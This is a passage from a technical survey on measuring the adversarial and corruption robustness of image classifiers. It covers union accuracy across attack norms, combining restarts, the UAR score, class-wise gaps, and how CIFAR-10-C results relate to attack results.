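| ℓ∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Worst attack for each image | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% |
| All attacks | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 47.0% |

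Multi steepest descent has a mean accuracy only 1.3 points higher than training on all attacks, a gap that could be chance with 1,000 images, but its union accuracy is 6.4 points higher. The gap in the mean is smaller because the method's 5.5-point lead on ℓ∞ counts for only a third of the mean. Training on all attacks also offsets part of that lead with small leads on ℓ2 and ℓ1, which don't help against an attacker who can use ℓ∞.

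In both tables, union accuracy is at most 4.5 points below the lowest single-norm accuracy. A reader who has only the separate accuracies can therefore use the lowest as a rough estimate of union accuracy, though it is always an upper bound.

Averaging several attacks in the same norm is harder to justify, because every weak attack raises the score. The ℓ1-trained network in the second table had 69.1% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD, 35.5% under an attack that adds black and white specks, and 8.4% under a gradient-free attack. The mean is 37.7%, but the network classified only 7.9% of the images correctly under all three attacks.

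### The union depends on its list

Two union accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same attacks at the same limits. *S2O* (2026), which adds a regularisation term to adversarial training, reports union accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in three norms, at two sets of limits. The first set is ℓ∞ 2/255, ℓ2 0.5 and ℓ1 12, and the second is ℓ∞ 8/255, ℓ2 1.5 and ℓ1 12. In the first set, every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, which is within the ℓ2 limit, so a perfect ℓ2 attack would make the ℓ∞ attack redundant and leave a union of two norms. In the second set, ℓ∞ perturbations can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit, so all three norms matter.

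Union accuracies on harder data sets are still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mixture of smaller expert networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Two earlier methods reached 15.86% and 15.21% (multi steepest descent). On ImageNet-100, the three methods reached 39.65%, 37.52% and 35.84%, in the same order.

Adding attacks can lower union accuracy but cannot raise it. *Auto-ART* summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average accuracy had improved. This result rules out any claim that the models are generally robust, but it is less useful for ranking them, since they all fail.

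An attacker can also combine perturbations instead of choosing between them. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use part of one limit and the rest of the other, for example half the allowed rotation and half of ε. On the network trained on the worse of ℓ∞ and rotation attacks, accuracy fell from the union's 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They regard the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 mixture as no stronger than the union, which fits their proof for linear classifiers. The extra searching could account for that 3-point drop, but the drop of almost 10 points with rotations is harder to explain that way.

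### Three ways to combine restarts

Random restarts raise the same problem within one attack. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD three times on ten images. The first run breaks images 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second breaks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the third breaks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean over the three runs | 56.7% |
| Worst single run | 50% |
| An image fails if any run breaks it | 40% |

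Only the last treatment matches the definition of robust accuracy, which takes the minimum over all allowed perturbations for each image separately. All three runs search the same allowed set, so a perturbation from any of them proves that the image is vulnerable. The worst single run leaves out image 5, although the evaluator has already found a perturbation that breaks it. (Networks with random outputs are an exception, because a single wrong label can be luck.)

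More runs make the mean more precise but don't bring it closer to robust accuracy. If each run had an independent 10% chance of causing each image to be misclassified, mean accuracy would stay at about 90% however many runs there were, but only 35% of the images would be classified correctly in all of ten runs. Real runs are much less independent. In Croce and Hein's test at ℓ∞ 8/255, going from one PGD start to ten lowered accuracy by only half a point. Maini, Wong and Kolter found drops of 5 to 10 points with up to ten restarts of all their attacks, and especially large effects for gradient-free attacks. Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, although Maini, Wong and Kolter say that Tramèr and Boneh's paper mentions none and suggest that its accuracies could therefore be too high.

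Papers don't always make clear how they combine results across restarts. *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation* (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2019) reports "the worst performance of 5 random initialization runs". Read literally, that is the lowest of five accuracies, which can be higher than the share of images classified correctly under attack in all five runs.

They also train each network with five seeds and report the mean. Averaging is right for seeds because the mean estimates how well the training method works on average. But an attacker faces one finished network and can restart the attack as often as time allows.

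### Attacks that the developers did not train against

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tests how networks handle attacks that their developers never considered, something that adding attacks to training doesn't show. It reserves six attacks for evaluation. One is an ℓ1 attack and another, called Elastic, warps the image. The other four optimise patches of fog, snowflakes, a striped texture called Gabor noise, or changes to the image's JPEG encoding. The fog and snow resemble CIFAR-10-C corruptions, but the attacks adjust their details to do the most harm.

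These attacks have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues compare each result with that of networks trained against the same attack. For an attack *A* at six strengths, the score, called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR), is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here Acc is the tested network's accuracy. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that a network with a fixed architecture reached at that strength after adversarial training against *A*. A score of 100 means that the tested network does as well overall as networks trained for this attack. The summary score, mUAR, is the plain mean over the six reserved attacks.

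On CIFAR-10, the reference accuracies for ℓ∞ are 91.0, 87.8, 81.6, 71.3, 46.5 and 23.1% at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which add up to 401.3. An invented network with 88, 80, 66, 40, 10 and 0% has a total of 284 and a UAR of 70.8. Another with 70, 65, 60, 50, 30 and 9% has the same total and score, although it is 10 points better at ε = 8 and 18 points worse at ε = 1. (The reference accuracy of 71.3% at ε = 8 is not comparable with the robust accuracies in earlier sections, because Kang and colleagues' attacks aim for one randomly chosen wrong class.)

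Testing at several attack strengths still prevents some mistakes. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist weak Elastic attacks but failed against strong ones, so testing at only one mild strength would have been misleading.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, with training limits on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
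| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training limit from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5. An evaluator who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network that does worse on unfamiliar attacks. The best ℓ2-trained network had an mUAR of 50.7, and training on both norms together raised it only to 50.9.

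A mean makes more sense here than for a known list of attacks, because the six attacks stand in for unknown future ones. It estimates how well a defence carries over to a typical new attack. It doesn't give the share of images that would be classified correctly under all six, and it can hide a failure on one of them. For example, mUAR rose from 14.0 to 50.7 with ℓ2 training, which improved results substantially on every reserved attack except fog.

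### Classes

Robust accuracy is also an average over classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares a standard ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, using PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. The table shows accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates, for the two easiest and two hardest classes.

| Class | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
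|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Mean of all ten classes | about 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

(Some of these figures differ by up to 2 points elsewhere in the paper.)

The accuracy gap between automobiles and cats is 9.5 points with standard training. After adversarial training, it is 28.7 points on clean images and 48.4 points under attack. Lower clean accuracy on cats explains only part of the gap under attack. PGD causes the network to misclassify about 73% of the cat images that it labels correctly before the attack, compared with 30% of the automobile images. With 1,000 images per class, sampling error is between 1 and 2 points, far too small to explain these gaps.

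Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes as negligible before adversarial training. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, find that they already exist in normally trained models and that adversarial training tends to widen them. The table fits the second description better. The standard network's error rate is about six times as high on cats as on automobiles, and the ratio is nearly the same for the adversarially trained network's clean error rate. Adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, which added far more percentage points of error on cats because their error rate was higher to begin with.

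Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, using a model in which two classes form clouds of points around two centres. The more spread-out cloud is harder to classify. Training a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks has the same effect as moving the centres closer together. The best boundary then shifts towards the harder class, so the classifier makes more errors on that class and fewer on the easier one. On CIFAR-10, errors on clean images rose even for the easiest classes, so the model can at most explain why they rose more for the hard classes.

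Newer networks have similar weaknesses. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes for a ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD. Its training method improved robust accuracy on both considerably but slightly lowered it on some of the easier classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports worst-class accuracy alongside the average and finds that two passes of extra training can raise worst-class accuracy while the average stays the same or falls slightly. Comparing only the averages would show no improvement or a small loss.

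Worst-class accuracy is unreliable when each class has few test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class, so an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of 100 such estimates is low partly by chance. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore reports accuracy on the worst 10% of classes for CIFAR-100. It also reports the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their mean, where lower is better. That ratio can improve while the worst class declines. If five classes have 20% robust accuracy and five have 60%, the ratio is 0.50. If one class has 10% and nine have 50%, the ratio is 0.26, although the worst class is half as accurate.

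The mean over classes is the right figure for comparing training methods when every class is equally common and equally important. The worst class matters more when an attacker can choose what to attack. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most vulnerable class is "human". The network in the table has a robust accuracy of 17.3%, not 43.6%, against an attacker who needs only one type of object to be misread. If errors on one particular class are the dangerous ones, the evaluator should report that class, even if another is worse. If the mix of classes in use is known, the evaluator can weight each class's accuracy by how common the class is. With 80% cats and 20% automobiles, the same network would classify 27.0% of attacked images correctly.

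## What corruption scores and attack scores say about each other

Testing a network on CIFAR-10-C takes one pass through the network per corrupted image. AutoAttack can take thousands of passes for each image the network still classifies correctly, and it still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The two scores don't agree closely enough on how networks rank for evaluators to run the faster CIFAR-10-C test and skip the attack.

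### Networks with both scores

RobustBench lists corruption accuracy and ℓ∞ robust accuracy separately, and only six CIFAR-10 networks appear on both lists. One had standard training, and the other five had adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. Of those five, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained two in 2020, and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues trained one in 2021. The other two come from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, both from 2022. The table also includes NoisyMix, which has one of the two highest corruption accuracies.

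| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Drop in points | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 73.46% | 21.3 | 0.0% |
| Rebuffi, extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% | 9.4 | 66.58% |
| Gowal, extra data | 91.10% | 81.84% | 9.3 | 65.88% |
| Augmentation strategy | 88.71% | 80.12% | 8.6 | 57.81% |
| Large perturbation bounds | 85.32% | 76.78% | 8.5 | 58.04% |
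| Gowal, no extra data | 85.29% | 76.37% | 8.9 | 57.20% |
| NoisyMix | 96.73% | 92.78% | 4.0 | – |

The standard network and Gowal's network without extra data differ by only 2.9 points on corrupted images but by 57.2 points under attack. None of the top 17 networks for corruption accuracy, including NoisyMix, has a result on the RobustBench ℓ∞ list. NoisyMix beats all five adversarially trained networks by at least 10 points on corrupted images, but it had no adversarial training, so its accuracy under attack at 8/255 is probably very low, far below theirs.

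Those five rank in the same order by corruption accuracy as by clean accuracy. Their corruption accuracy is 8.5 to 9.4 points below their clean accuracy, while their accuracy under attack ranges from 57% to 67%. Subtracting nine points from each clean accuracy therefore predicts the corruption score to within half a point. Extra data raised the Gowal network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its corruption accuracy by 5.5, so the gain on corrupted images is no evidence of greater robustness to corruption.

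In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues subtract clean accuracy from accuracy on corrupted images, much as relative mCE does with errors. By that measure, Gowal's network without extra data is much more robust than the standard network, because its accuracy drops by 8.9 points rather than 21.3. But its accuracy on corrupted images is only 2.9 points higher.

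The norm used in training affects corruption accuracy too. Gowal and colleagues also trained the same architecture against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5, again without extra data. That network's accuracy drops only 6.0 points, from 90.90% on clean images to 84.90% on corrupted ones. Its corruption accuracy is 8.5 points higher than that of the ℓ∞-trained version.

### Why a small training ε works best for corruptions

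*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports corruption accuracy for ℓ∞ adversarial training at different values of ε. A ResNet-18 scored 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with ε = 1/255, and 73.8% with ε = 8/255, the usual choice for resisting attacks of that size. Adversarial training at 8/255 therefore left this network slightly less accurate on corrupted images than standard training did.

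Corruption accuracy is clean accuracy minus the drop under corruption, and adversarial training lowers both. At ε = 1/255, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points, from 95.1% to 93.3%, while the drop shrank by 10 points, from 20.6 to 10.6, so corruption accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Other ResNet-18 networks trained at 8/255 have a clean accuracy of about 84%. If the 8/255 network here was similar, its drop was still about 10 points, so raising ε from 1/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points and barely reduced the drop.

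This explains much of the disagreement in earlier work. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks did no better on ImageNet-C than standard ones, while Ford and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10-C. Both groups tested published networks whose developers had chosen ε to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is close to the point where the gain and the loss cancel, so the architecture and training settings can determine which is larger. The ResNet-18 lost 0.7 points, but the five larger networks in the table beat their standard counterpart by 3 to 9 points, though some used extra data.

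Gains were smaller on larger images. With the best ε for each norm, corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 47.5% to only 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training. A published network with an untuned ε could easily show no gain.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness may be avoidable. Siedel and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest two CIFAR-10 images with different labels and found 0.212 on the 0 to 1 scale. Half of that is 27/255, so a classifier could in principle label every image correctly and keep the same label everywhere within 8/255 of it. Adding uniform random noise of up to 0.01 during training gave their networks the best clean accuracy, slightly better than training without noise. But random noise is much easier to resist than an attack, and the distance between existing images doesn't guarantee that every image between them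 keeps its label. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images within 8/255 that people no longer recognised as the original class.

### Noise is longer than an attack but less well aimed

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives it an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, 11 times the usual ℓ2 attack limit of 0.5. A network can still classify most noisy images correctly while misclassifying most attacked ones.

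Noise spreads across 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 in any single direction. An attack of length 0.5 aimed at the nearest error moves the image five times as far towards that error as the noise typically does.

The flat-boundary example that Ford and colleagues give is one case of a general formula. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a network gets wrong, when the noise has standard deviation σ. If the boundary of the error region is flat, the distance from the clean image *x*₀ to the nearest error is

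$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so −Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number of standard deviations beyond which a share μ of the distribution lies in one tail. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away when σ is 0.1, that number must be 5, which makes μ about 0.0000003. A classifier with a flat boundary therefore withstands every ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on this image only if it misclassifies fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies.

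CIFAR-10-C can't detect an error rate that low, because it contains only one copy of each test image at that noise level. Networks' actual error rates are also far higher. Ford and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15, and it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### What the argument assumes

The formula needs two assumptions: that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, and that the boundary near the image is roughly flat. The second is only an approximation for real networks. For one CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.04, the formula put the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, while PGD found one at 0.159. (The paper gives the error rate under noise as 0.21%, but the predicted distance requires about 2.1%.)

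Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to error regions of any shape, not just those with a flat boundary. If a network gets less than half of the noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.128 of an error. Changing the architecture or training method can't raise this limit unless it lowers the error rate.

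But the theorem applies to noisy images, while robust accuracy is measured with attacks that start from clean ones. Suppose a network classifies every image within a distance of 5 from *x*₀ correctly and every image farther away incorrectly. It would misclassify almost every noisy copy of *x*₀, since they lie about 5.5 away, but no attack on *x*₀ smaller than 5 would succeed. Real boundaries probably do not look like this, but the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a milder example. Adversarial training made it more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy under noise.

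The argument also does not work in reverse. High accuracy under noise does not guarantee high accuracy under attack, because an error region with little volume can still lie close to the clean image. The argument does not cover corruptions such as fog and contrast either, and adversarial training can lower accuracy on them.

Adversarial training with a tiny ε can improve accuracy under much larger corruptions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* used an ℓ2 limit of only 0.1 in training, while the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are at least ten times as large on average. Part of the explanation is that moving the nearest error a little farther away can remove a large share of the errors under noise. If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1, moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 away from the image cuts the error rate from 16% to 2%.

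ℓ2 length is still a crude measure of how hard a corruption is. The same paper found that a distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by the internal features they produce in a neural network, tracked error rates more closely and rose more steadily with severity. Adversarial training based on a simplified version of that distance reached 84.1% corruption accuracy, compared with 83.4% for ordinary ℓ2 training. That is a small gain, but it suggests that the choice of distance limits how much attack training can help with corruptions.

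### Using noise to check a claim about attacks

Gradient masking can inflate PGD accuracy but not noise accuracy, because the noise test uses no gradients. In the published version of their paper, Ford and colleagues propose error under noise as a practical test for new defences. They applied the test to ImageNet defences that had relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

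If a defence is claimed to improve robustness to attacks but doesn't improve accuracy under noise, the claim is therefore suspect. This doesn't prove masking, since the MNIST network would fail the same check even though its robustness to small ℓ∞ perturbations is real. A defence can also pass the check without being strong, because training on noise directly improves accuracy under noise but only moderately improves robustness to attacks.

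### Attacks on images that are already corrupted

An image can be both corrupted and attacked, as when a camera in fog faces an attacker, and neither of the two usual scores covers that case. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures it by attacking images that have already shifted from the original test data. It tests 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, on 23 kinds of shift across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 shifts are the 15 standard corruption types, each at all five severity levels, and four other image collections, including CIFAR-10.1. The attack, MM5, is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

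On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, robust accuracy was on average 18 points lower on the corrupted images than on the original ones. It fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under contrast, two corruptions that also cause large losses without an attack. A network's robust accuracy on the original images predicted its robust accuracy on the corrupted ones well, and the relation was nearly linear for many of the shifts.

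That correlation is between two attack scores. Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images and ordinary accuracy on the changed ones. For example, one network in their results had 66.2% robust accuracy on the original images and 70.6% ordinary accuracy on the changed ones, while another had 64.7% and 77.2%. Choosing the first network for its higher robust accuracy would mean gaining 1.5 points under attack but losing 6.6 points on changed images that were not attacked.

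Clean accuracy was a better predictor of ordinary accuracy on corrupted images, at least for adversarially trained networks. Under Gaussian and shot noise, it explained about 80% of the variation in accuracy among these networks, but almost none among networks with standard training. This fits the nearly constant nine-point drop in the RobustBench results.

Li and colleagues also report that networks with higher robust accuracy lose more robust accuracy when the images change, and they describe the returns as diminishing. The loss is larger in percentage points, since the best network in their main table fell from 70.7% to 44.4% and the lowest-ranked one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the best network kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the lowest-ranked one kept 58%, so the best network's relative loss was slightly smaller.

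Some failures are much more severe than the general trend suggests. For networks trained with helper-based adversarial training (HAT), robust accuracy fell by as much as 46 points under Gaussian noise (the average was 9), 43 under impulse noise (average 12) and 38 under shot noise (average 8). RobustBench lists HAT networks with robust accuracies between 57% and 63%, so a 46-point loss leaves 11% to 17%.

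Averaging makes this failure look small. Li and colleagues' score for changed images gives half its weight to the corruptions and half to the four other collections. The three noise types together count for 10% of the score, so HAT's extra losses of 31, 37 and 30 points lower it by only 3.3 points. In the main table, a HAT network with 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images scores 35.1% on the changed ones, while another network with 60.1% on the original images scores 38.2%. A reader couldn't tell from this three-point gap that the HAT network nearly collapses under noise.

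### Combining clean, corruption and attack accuracy

Combining clean accuracy, accuracy under corruption and accuracy under attack into a single score requires choosing a weight for each. With equal weights, a one-point gain under attack offsets a one-point loss on clean images. The standard network in the first table then scores (94.78 + 73.46 + 0) / 3 = 56.1, and Gowal's network without extra data scores 73.0.

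Using the equally weighted average to forecast accuracy in use means assuming that an attacker has altered a third of all images. If instead 80% of the images were clean, 19% corrupted and 1% attacked, the standard network would classify 89.8% of them correctly and Gowal's network 83.3%. With 19% still corrupted, Gowal's network would be more accurate overall only if attackers had altered more than about 11% of the images. Such a forecast makes little sense for security, however, because an attacker can choose which images to alter and may need only one success.

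An equally weighted average also counts clean accuracy more than once. The network from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* scores 75.5, and the one from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* scores 73.4. The first leads by 3.4 points on clean images and 3.3 on corrupted ones. Both networks lose almost the same accuracy between clean and corrupted images, so the lead on corrupted images mostly repeats the lead on clean ones. Among networks like these, an extra point of clean accuracy comes with nearly a point of corruption accuracy, so together they raise the average as much as almost two points of accuracy under attack would.

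The choice of ε also changes the trade-off between corruption robustness and attack robustness in the averaged score. Near ε = 0, the attack score mostly adds weight to clean accuracy, and at a very large ε it no longer affects the ranking. Two evaluators could therefore use the same weights and still rank the networks differently because they used different values of ε.

A combined score can rank a network very differently from ordinary robust accuracy. Li and colleagues average robust accuracy on changed images with robust accuracy under six unfamiliar attacks on the original images. A network trained with a method called hypersphere embedding ranked 70th for ordinary robust accuracy but third on the combined score, with 32.4% on changed images and 46.2% under the unfamiliar attacks. The fourth-place network had 42.4% and 35.4%. The two networks' combined scores, 39.3 and 38.9, are nearly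 equal, although each network leads by at least 10 points on one of the two parts.

A combined score often isn't needed. The five adversarially trained networks on both RobustBench lists form ten pairs. In nine of them, one network is better on clean images, on corrupted images and under attack, so it would have the higher combined score whatever the weights. In the tenth pair, the two networks from 2022, one scores over 3 points higher on both clean and corrupted images but 0.23 points lower under attack.
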